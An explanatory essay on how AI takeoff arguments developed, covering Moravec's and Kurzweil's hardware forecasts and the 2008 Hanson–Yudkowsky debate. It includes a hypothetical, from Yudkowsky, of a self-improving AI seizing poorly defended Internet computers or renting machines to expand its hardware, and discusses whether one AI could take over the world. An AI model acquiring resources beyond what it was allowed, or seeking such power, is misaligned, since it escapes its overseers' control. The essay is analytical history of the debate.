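# From insight to compute: how the main variable in AI takeoff arguments changed, 2008 to 2026

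## Terms, and the hardware forecasts made before 2008

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or from doing part of the work of human researchers, to far beyond human ability. If AI systems could do half of a laboratory's research one year and outdo every researcher there two years later, the takeoff would have lasted about two years. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast a takeoff would go, and who would end up with the results, in a long exchange of blog posts. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts, which are the source of much of the subject's vocabulary.

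Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought something other than computing hardware mattered most. Yudkowsky emphasized *insight*, meaning a discovery about how to build minds that makes many later problems easier to solve. Hanson emphasized accumulated knowledge and software copies of human brains. With deep learning, progress came to track computing power, and from 2020 researchers built their takeoff models around it, until findings in 2026 reopened the question of how much algorithms contribute.

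An *intelligence explosion* is growth in AI ability that feeds on itself because AI does the work of improving AI, as when a system finds a more efficient way to train its successor and the successor finds the next one. Yudkowsky's word *FOOM* means a takeoff that is very fast and happens inside one system or project. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Its unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Forecasters before 2008 mostly counted speed, in operations per second or in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while later ones usually count the total that goes into training a system. A machine that does a trillion floating-point operations a second does about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ in a day. An *algorithm* is the procedure a program follows. A chess program that discards bad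 moves early can play as well on a slow machine as a cruder program does on a fast one.

In the 2008 debate, *architecture* meant the general design of a mind, and *content* meant the knowledge, skills and routines the mind holds. A Finn and a Korean have the same brain architecture but different content, such as the languages they speak. An *emulation*, or *em*, is a working software copy of a particular person's scanned brain. An em of an engineer would remember the engineer's childhood and could do the engineer's job.

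Three questions about AI are easily confused: when it will reach human level, how fast it will improve after that, and whether the gains will stay in one project or spread through the whole economy (the question of *locality*). Answering one settles little about the others. Human-level AI might arrive in 2090 and surpass everyone within a week, or arrive in 2030 and take decades to do so, with the gains spread across ten thousand competing firms. In November 2008, Hanson listed among his points of agreement with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed widely about how likely a single hand-coded system was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability at under 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%.

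The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument leaves open how much better each design is than the last and how long each one takes, so it is compatible with an explosion over a weekend or over a century. The argument also doesn't involve hardware. Good thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both.

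### Reading a date off the hardware

The first people to put numbers on the question of *when* took a quite different approach. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started from computer vision. As a student in the early 1970s, he found that his laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated the shortfall. He reckoned that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as edge detection, each to an image of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this factor to 100,000 because not every operation has to cover the whole image. For the nervous system as a whole, he settled on a gap of about a million, which he thought electronics could close in a decade. He compared the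 problem to building an aircraft, which is miserable work without a strong engine, whereas "with enough power anything will fly" and the aerodynamics can be refined afterwards.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of the field, and he doubted nearly all of this. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he argued that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but that with the ideas then current, even a billion times more processing power might not be enough. He thought the field lacked the necessary theory and, as Moravec remembered it, joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. He did allow that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

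*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) contains the best-known version of the arithmetic, which has three steps. Moravec revisited them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

1. Take a piece of the nervous system whose job is well understood, the retina, and ask what a computer needs to do the same job. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about a billion (10⁹) operations a second, which Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* equates with one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time.
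2. Scale up to the whole brain. Going by the number of neurons, Moravec multiplied by ten thousand and got ten trillion (10¹³) operations a second.
3. Extend the historical fall in the price of computing until that much power is affordable.

This last step extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, to the price of computing in general. If the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. Moravec later remembered the projection as being for a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030.

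Moravec (1998) redid the estimate a decade later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He counted a million edge or motion detections in each image, 100 computer instructions for each detection and ten images a second, which again gives 10⁹ instructions a second for the retina. This time he scaled up to the whole brain by volume instead of neuron count, reasoning that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the target rose tenfold to 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach it before 2030, almost the same date as in his earlier forecast, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

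The reasoning fits in one line. If a mind needs $N$ operations a second, a given budget buys $H_0$ of them in year $T_0$, and the amount it buys doubles every $d$ years, then the hardware arrives in year

$$T = T_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{N}{H_0}.$$

Moravec's toy example starts from a workstation with 100 MIPS. The target of 100 million MIPS is a million times greater, or about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year. Forecasts of this kind looked robust because the date depends on the logarithm of the target. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times too low, the date slips by only 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years.

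Estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called scaling up from small samples of nerve tissue a "risky extrapolation". *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, instead of scaling up from the retina. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure. At one doubling a year, a two-thousandfold increase takes eleven years, yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine to reach his figure around 2023. He arrived at that date partly because he thought the doubling time was itself shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to about one by 2000, and partly because he assumed that computers would do brain-like calculations at least a hundred times more cheaply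 than ordinary ones.

Kurzweil also extended the method beyond Moravec's home computer. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, reconstructs his 2005 book's argument for a "Singularity" in 2045, his name for a rupture in history caused by extremely rapid technological change. The argument compares estimates of how much computation the world will buy each year with a figure of 10²⁶ calculations a second for all living human brains together. This comparison therefore had to support a claim about the pace of change as well as one about when human-level AI would arrive.

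### The software premise

Both forecasts give a date for hardware. Turning that into a date for AI requires the assumption that adequate software will follow fairly soon after the hardware suffices. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected to get the software by copying the brain. Engineers would slice and scan a frozen brain, or later send blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one, and reproduce the design. Moravec relied on trial and error. Evolution had arrived at intelligence through a finite number of survival experiments, by his estimate no more than 10¹⁸, and engineers with cheap computers could repeat the process much faster. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), also discusses the brain's processing power and the hardware trend first, then ways of creating the software. All three treat software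 as a separate problem and base their timing on hardware.

Moravec had evidence for this ordering. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more researchers shared the money, and that progress in AI was disappointing over those decades. Then the power per program began to double yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines started to transcribe speech and drive across country. Chess was an exception that supported his case, because computer companies had always lent chess programmers their biggest machines, and chess programs had improved all along. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth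 of his brainpower to chess. That fraction looks chosen to fit, but the broader correlation between computing power and progress in AI is harder to dismiss.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, challenged the correlation between hardware and AI progress. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought those fields were limited by processor speed. They had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world, and there was no particular reason for progress in those fields to track hardware. Moravec answered that unconscious human know-how needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers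 were given enormous computing power overnight, but he still thought that under current circumstances "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

Moravec then considered the tradeoff between researchers and computing power. In his toy model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten are fired and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model lacked an economic *production function*, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. He noted that without some penalty for adding more workers at once, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. In the same commentary, Anders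 Sandberg offered a much higher estimate of the brain's speed, then asked how much algorithms matter. Moravec mentioned that robots might do better with something more specialized than neural nets, and deferred further discussion to his next book.

The first of the 1988 milestones came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their speed at over ten trillion operations a second, the power that *Mind Children* had assigned to a humanlike mind. The system cost less than Moravec had expected and arrived several years sooner, but no humanlike mind resulted. This doesn't refute Moravec, who had by then raised the requirement tenfold and who observed that nobody was using such machines for robotics, but it does show that a correct hardware forecast is little help in predicting AI until people know what to run on the hardware.

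### Yudkowsky gives up the arithmetic

Yudkowsky once used these forecasts himself. In "The Weak Inside View", a post of 18 November 2008 in the collected debate, he recalled talking about Moore's law and the arrival date of "human-equivalent hardware", as Moravec did. He stopped when he saw that the calculation assumes a copy of the brain's own algorithms. Someone who designs a mind with different algorithms, to run on fast serial chips, has no reason to expect it to need the same amount of hardware. He wrote that "how much hardware you needed depended on how smart you were".

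$N$ in the formula now depends on the quality of the design, which nobody can know before the design exists, rather than on a fact about the brain that better measurements of the retina could settle. McCarthy had made the same point in 1976. If a well-programmed PDP-10 was enough, then $N$ was already below $H_0$, the date was in the past, and only the ideas were missing. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind might run on a desktop computer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $N$, even a millionfold error amounts to only 20 doublings, but that is as many as Moravec's entire 20-year forecast covers.

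The same post contains a second objection, about the speed of progress after AI arrives. Yudkowsky argued that human engineers produce Moore's law, and that its pace presumably has something to do with how fast they think. Kurzweil extended his curves well past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain, as though humans would still be designing the chips. Yudkowsky accepted extending the graph from 2008 to 2015, but he thought the old trend would be a poor guide if minds running a million times faster than human ones took over the engineering. He expected progress to speed up in that case, but declined to say by how much or whether growth would stay exponential.

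Yudkowsky admitted that he had felt "betrayed" by the Moore's law arithmetic and had since limited himself to qualitative predictions. He defended this habit by distinguishing three kinds of forecasting problem. If each part is precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket, one can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. If there are many similar past cases, it is better to go by how those turned out. For something new with new causes, he thought the best available method was to picture the causes and draw loose conclusions only where the support was heavily on one side. He conceded that he had, to some extent, come up with this defence after reaching his conclusion.

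The 2008 debate was partly a reaction against the hardware forecasts, most plainly on Yudkowsky's side, though Hanson had been criticizing them ten years earlier. That reaction left Yudkowsky without a quantity to measure. He could say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested production functions, as he had to Moravec, and proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote in a post that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to yield numbers. Hanson commented under the post that it was time for Yudkowsky to set out the analysis he did have of why hand-coded AI should appear within the next few decades, and why it should come as one machine suddenly able to take over the world.

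## Yudkowsky's case for insight, 2008

After Yudkowsky stopped deriving dates from hardware, he needed another reason to expect AI to speed up. He gave one in about three weeks of posts in November and December 2008. The posts, now part of his book with Hanson, discuss evolution nearly as much as computers. His basic concept is the *optimization process*, anything that reliably finds very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. If someone took a car apart and reassembled the pieces at random, the result would almost certainly not drive, so whatever arranged them into a car did a lot of optimization. Human engineers are optimization processes, and so is natural selection, which has no foresight and works by trial and error.

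To explain how fast such a process goes, Yudkowsky broke its speed into three factors:

- *Optimization slope* is the number and quality of the improvements within easy reach of the current design.
- *Optimization resources* are what the process can spend on searching, such as computing power, trials, sensory data or, for natural selection, the number of animals.
- *Optimization efficiency* is how much searching a given amount of resources buys. It depends on the design of the searcher and on what the searcher already knows.

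In symbols (Yudkowsky didn't use any here, and multiplying the factors is a simplification), the speed is

$$v = s \cdot E(R),$$

where $s$ is the slope, $R$ the resources and $E$ the efficiency curve. Hardware is one of the things in $R$, so it affects the speed only by way of $E$, and if that curve is nearly flat, more hardware does almost nothing. Natural selection has a rather flat one. A larger population tries more mutations, but Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution rises only with the logarithm of the population, and stops rising once every nearby mutation turns up in each generation. By that rule, going from a million animals to a trillion would merely double the speed.

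The same framework lies behind Yudkowsky's objection to extending Kurzweil's curves. In a June 2008 post, he proposed plotting the optimization power going in against the products coming out, rather than progress over time, since that relationship might still hold if the optimizer changed. He found it plausible that a series of drugs worth five IQ points each would shorten the world economy's doubling time to about seven years, because brains would still work in much the same way. He did not think the same reasoning applied to an AI that redesigned itself.

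### How progress can jump

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of 24 November, Yudkowsky described three ways progress can jump even if the pressure driving it does not increase. He added recursion the next day.

In a *cascade*, one development leads to another of a different kind. Farming kept people in one place, which allowed repeated trade. Trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thought farming mattered because of these later developments. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had done a hundred times as much useful thinking, at least before writing. He guessed that human brains had evolved in a similar way, with one improvement making the next possible in a series that never started in chimpanzees.

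In a *cycle*, the output of a process becomes its input and the same thing happens again. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At $k = 0.9994$, one fission leads to about 1,700 in all before the chain dies out. At $k = 1.0006$, the value the pile reached on 2 December 1942, the reaction keeps growing until somebody stops it. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, with the intensity doubling every two minutes, so it grew by a factor of about 16,000. Adding one brick or moving a control rod another twelve inches can make the difference between the two cases. Software can't cycle this neatly, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code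 twice. Still, Yudkowsky thought that one could look at a self-improving AI in broad terms and ask how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average.

An *insight* makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary species that evolves arithmetic piecemeal. It evolves the ability to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and eventually has so many special cases that general addition would no longer help it survive. A person who understands addition gets all of these cases at once. Evolution mostly works piecemeal, though he allowed that the ribosome is something like an insight, because it can build a far wider range of proteins than the cell needed when the ribosome first evolved. Of the three factors, an insight raises efficiency, so the same resources are enough to search much more of the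 space. But an insight doesn't cycle, because repeating what Newton did wouldn't produce a calculus twice as powerful.

*Recursion* happens when an AI works on its own design. Suppose an AI that uses algorithm X to store and retrieve memories is given the ordinary programming job of finding a better algorithm. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and start the next job with an improved memory. Humans invented writing and science, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains in this way. The inventor of Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, could not rewire his brain to follow it. Yudkowsky considered recursion the biggest reason to expect a break with the past, and also the hardest to analyze.

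### Fizzle or explode

The posts of 1 and 2 December, the second of which is "Hard Takeoff", contain the central argument. It starts with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after $t$ years is

$$y = mt,$$

with $m$ equal to ten dollars a year. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the income grows along with the total:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = e^{mt},$$

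leaving out constants, and with $m$ now an interest rate. Human researchers improving an AI resemble the first case, since their own intelligence stays fixed however good the AI gets. An AI that improves itself resembles the second.

A few days later, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", Yudkowsky explained how to tell the two cases apart. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year has used past earnings to raise future ones, but only once. Their total earnings after $t$ years go from $100{,}000t$ to $100{,}500t$. If someone instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, their holdings grow as $100{,}000\,e^{0.04t}$, doubling about every 17 years. His test is to imagine giving the person extra money and ask whether their earning power rises as a result.

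He applied this test to the common claim that Moore's law was already recursive because chip designers use computers. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second, which is a very weak loop. (He didn't work at Intel, he noted, and was ready to be corrected.) Then he imagined the engineers themselves as software running on the chips they design. If speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' own time, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and all the doublings together fit into 36 months. With $y$ as the time the engineers have experienced, the equation is

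$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = -\ln(C - t),$$

which goes to infinity at the finite time $C$. Physics would prevent that, and the loop can also stall. If chips stopped improving for ten years of the engineers' own time, everyone in the simulation would have to wait those ten years out, though they would pass quickly for anyone outside.

The clearest feedback loop in Yudkowsky's posts runs through hardware. He considered it a toy model, writing that it wasn't "the tiniest bit realistic" and that it avoided the hard part of the problem, because its engineers get faster without getting smarter. Hanson, commenting on the post, thought the model left out what even the simplest growth models include.

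Yudkowsky actually relied on an argument about a longer chain, from natural selection to brains to knowledge and technology. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, which improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains then stayed about the same for ten thousand years, while the knowledge and technology they produced grew exponentially or somewhat faster. In a self-improving AI, the last link of this chain connects to the first, because the AI produces a better AI. Yudkowsky concluded that such a system's improvement should either fizzle out or explode. For the system to improve at a pace humans would find gradual, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate throughout, a narrow range of possibilities he called the soft-takeoff "keyhole".

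Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that fizzles out. The first is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster and can also work on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find slightly more to improve. The total gain goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never gets past 25%, like a pile with $k = 0.2$. The second example, Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules, and some revisions led to others before the process stopped. Yudkowsky thought it stopped because Eurisko lacked insight.

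Yudkowsky's evidence against the middle path came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate with a human-sized body. Evolution's blind search had evidently not run into diminishing returns on its way to human intelligence. He saw no reason for returns to start diminishing just as a more insightful kind of search took over, let alone at the exact rate needed to keep progress gradual. He conceded that intelligent designers might make the easy improvements first and then slow down where evolution had sped up.

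The bond equation alone doesn't establish any of this. With a small positive $m$, it describes slow growth that continues forever, neither a fizzle nor an explosion. The all-or-nothing result also depends on the judgment that returns on improvement are unlikely to stay in the middling range through so many links. In 2008 this was a judgment about how wide that range was, and later takeoff models turned it into a question about a parameter that people could try to measure.

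On 9 December, Yudkowsky expressed the same judgment in units of time. A 2 GHz processor does about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and would need more than a century to do 10¹⁹. He thought that an AI that exploded at all would probably take fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because four powers of ten is a narrow range on a scale that runs from the Planck time, far shorter than anything physicists can measure, to the age of the universe. He called this a fairly naive version of the argument, and it is, because it works only if the possible durations are spread evenly over some sixty powers of ten. An AI that starts out dependent on human programmers and human-built machines has an obvious reason to move at a human pace for a while.

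### What hardware was still for

Yudkowsky summarized his case as a T-shirt slogan, saying that Moore's law is exponential now and it would be odd if it stayed exponential with the improving computers doing the research. He immediately added that hardware improvement was "in some ways the least interesting factor here", and elsewhere he called Moore's law a red herring. Yet his argument relies a good deal on hardware.

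One reason is the *hardware overhang*, computing power that already exists and that a new algorithm could use at once. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, which may not require genius, or it finds profitable work and rents more machines with the proceeds. He suggested that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas early human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large.

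How much the extra hardware would help depends on the efficiency curve. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, and programs of that type need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in strength. Kasparov relied on the regularities of chess, and human players seem to rise through the rankings roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI might be somewhere between the two, so that 10,000 times the computing power would make its optimization only ten times as fast. If the relation is a power law with exponent $a$, then

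$$10 = 10{,}000^{a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\log 10}{\log 10{,}000} = 0.25.$$

At this exponent, doubling the hardware makes the search only 19% faster, and doubling the speed takes sixteen times the hardware. Still, the fifty-year program would shrink to five years, even before counting any feedback. The exponent deserves little weight, since it comes from one pair of invented numbers that other curves would fit equally well. But the example does show that hardware can matter a lot despite poor returns if enough of it arrives at once.

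Yudkowsky argued that a sudden increase in computing power could also push a slow system over a threshold, and he again used the uranium pile as an analogy. Adding uranium raises $k$ because each neutron passes through more uranium and is more likely to cause another fission, even though what happens when a neutron hits an atom stays the same. In the same way, every improvement the AI makes to its code would now apply to 10,000 times as much computing power and would do more to help find the next improvement. An AI whose self-improvement was about to peter out might take off without any new ideas. He limited this argument to systems that were already improving themselves, and didn't think more hardware would make a stupid program smart. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon.

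Yudkowsky also pointed to serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take one after another in a given time. Processors in 2008 ran at about 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, which is 20 million times slower. Neuroscientists had a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain uses billions of neurons at once largely to make up for this slowness, by looking up stored answers. If so, a medium-sized cluster of computers with the right software could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain.

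Yudkowsky also thought it mattered how the hardware was organized. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He therefore expected extra machines to achieve more if they were used to build one bigger mind than if they ran a larger number of ordinary ones.

Yudkowsky thought the overhang could be huge because he believed that sufficient hardware had existed for years. In a comment under Hanson's post "Whither Manufacturing?", he granted that Moravec had more or less correctly predicted the computers of 2008, but suspected that Moravec had set the requirement for a mind too high. Yudkowsky thought that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, and that a superintelligent designer could make do with substantially less. He reasoned that evolution hadn't designed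 the brain very cleverly and that slow neurons must waste a great deal of effort, but he said he had no real numbers behind the estimate. A desktop computer in 1996 carried out a few hundred million instructions a second, several hundred thousand times fewer than Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain.

If the estimate was anywhere near right, the date of AI depended mainly on when somebody had the necessary insights, while hardware affected how large the jump would be. Another decade of Moore's law would therefore do little to bring AI closer but would make its arrival more abrupt.

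### Hitting the problem with a big rock

Yudkowsky knew that many people hoped to get AI without such insights. On 7 December, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he listed some of their proposals. One was to work out how many operations the brain performs each second, raise the money for a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network on it. Others were to copy a scanned brain piece by piece, or to rerun evolution inside a computer. He compared these plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He conceded that copying the brain and simulating evolution would work eventually, given enough resources, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He didn't concede this for the neural network plan, the proposal that most resembles what AI laboratories later did.

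Yudkowsky objected that people who don't understand how intelligence works have no grounds for expecting a particular plan to produce it. He compared them to alchemists, who memorized long lists of things one could do with acid; the work became much easier once chemists understood what was going on. He also thought that people who built an AI they didn't understand would have no way to predict whether it would do any good. Hanson replied that some systems are just masses of detail, and that the record of insights in AI wasn't encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from how soon anyone will find them. The alchemy comparison helps little with either question, because chemistry turned out to have a compact theory but many other fields have not.

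Yudkowsky expected the sharpest break in an AI's development to come when it could do AI theory, meaning that it could rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as well as its own code. On 3 December, he used this idea to sort possible futures into those his analysis allowed and those it didn't. Programmers with only partial insight might build something less intelligent than themselves but much faster, which would improve itself to the level of a very smart human, come to understand intelligence and then undergo an intelligence explosion. Programmers with deep insight might deliberately build a self-modifying mind and keep it under control. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that programmers would gradually push an AI that couldn't improve itself up to average human ability.

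Yudkowsky said we should not see programmers smoothly improve this kind of AI to somewhat beyond the level of a very smart human without it ever understanding its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion. Nor should we see an AI improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also ruled out an economy of specialized AIs that trade skills and improve together, since programs with different architectures can't easily use what the others have learned. Events could contradict these predictions more plainly than the rest of his case, but he gave no dates for them.

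Yudkowsky thought that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, because real development would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback would magnify even small irregularities. One reader objected that someone who can't calculate the path also can't say that a gradual one is unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that calculating the path and judging whether a gradual one is likely are different problems. Predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is hard, but one can still estimate the size of the small region of space it would have to pass through to hit Earth. The reply is fair in principle, but astronomers get the size of that region from a well-tested theory of gravity, and Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of how returns on intelligence behave. He returned to the problem in a technical report in 2013.

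By 8 December, Yudkowsky had narrowed his uncertainty to how much of the problem of AI comes down to a few large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He wrote that he had worn himself out on a walk the day before, trying to work out the reasons for his view.

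## Hanson's case for content and emulation, 2008 to 2011

Hanson thought intelligence was nearly all detail. He had opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools each help to improve the others. UberTool plans to spend millions improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, but he counted at most three occasions when this had substantially sped up world economic growth.

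The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that it would have done much better even if Engelbart had seen the software of 2008. He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", because he thought a self-improving AI was more like a brain growing a bigger prefrontal cortex than an office getting a mouse.

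A few days later, Hanson listed conditions that let the best of several competitors get far ahead of the rest. One was *lumpy design*, his term for when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Another was secrecy, since competitors can copy whatever leaks out. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads than the first humans had, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He didn't expect AI to be lumpy or secret enough to reverse this pattern. That helps explain why he put the chance of a sudden, single, overwhelmingly powerful AI below 1%, while he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be 10% or more.

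Hanson thought economic history consisted of long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate, and that another jump might come within a century. Judging by the earlier jumps, the change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month. At the monthly rate, it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. He could accept this for the world as a whole, but he found it hard to believe that one machine could double its ability every hour or so, too fast for any other team to react.

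Hanson put the chance that the historical pattern would break down at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky thought the pattern was mostly a matter of labelling. In his view, anyone who put the human brain, agriculture, factories and an AI that improves itself under a single name had almost completed the argument by doing so. Hanson answered that economists had tested their concepts of growth on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had made up his own. In 2013 Hanson added that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years with only three great speedups, so one more factor probably wouldn't cause another speedup. He called this evidence useful but weak, which seems right given that there were only three speedups.

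### The race to copy a brain

Hanson expected brain emulations, or ems, to arrive before hand-coded AI. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coding was many decades from success, while trends in emulation technology suggested that ems were two to six decades away. An em also avoids the problem of detail, because it starts with everything the scanned person knows, even if nobody understands how the brain stores it.

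"Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, describes how the first ems might come about. Hanson thought an attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but he didn't think anyone could raise that much. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try and most of them to fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, perhaps at enormous expense, and the news would draw investors to its competitors. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

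The projects would then try to make their ems cheaper by simplifying the emulation in every way they could think of, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected "several orders of magnitude" of savings to come easily and further savings to quickly become hard. A few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements. Sales would begin when running an em cost substantially less than the wages of some profession with members available to scan.

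Hardware enters the scenario here, as the price of running an em. Suppose an hour of an em's work takes $n$ operations, at a price of $p$ each, and a human worker earns $w$ an hour. (The notation isn't Hanson's.) An em can undercut the worker once

$$n\,p < w.$$

The comparison is per hour of work done, because an em that runs twice as fast does two hours' work in one. Cheaper chips lower $p$ for every project, while a project that simplifies its emulation lowers only its own $n$. Cutting $n$ a thousandfold saves as much as halving $p$ about ten times, which would take about twenty years at one halving every two years. In Hanson's scenario, hardware has to become cheap enough for someone to run a first, inefficient em, and after that the quickest savings come from software.

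The economist James Miller, in a guest post the same day, treated hardware and software as substitutes, so the first em could use extra hardware to make up for inefficient software. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computer time instead of buying a $300 million computer. If a thousand hours were enough to prove that the em worked, the group could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for those hours. Miller guessed that such an em might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. But everyone would then expect Moore's law to make ems cheap eventually, and he thought governments would spend trillions trying to get there first.

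Once ems were cheap, their owners could make as many as they needed and give the fastest ones priority jobs, such as improving ems and designing computer chips. Hanson expected this to make the entire world economy speed up and settle into a new, faster rate of growth. The leading project might earn trillions, and the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he didn't see how either could take over the world.

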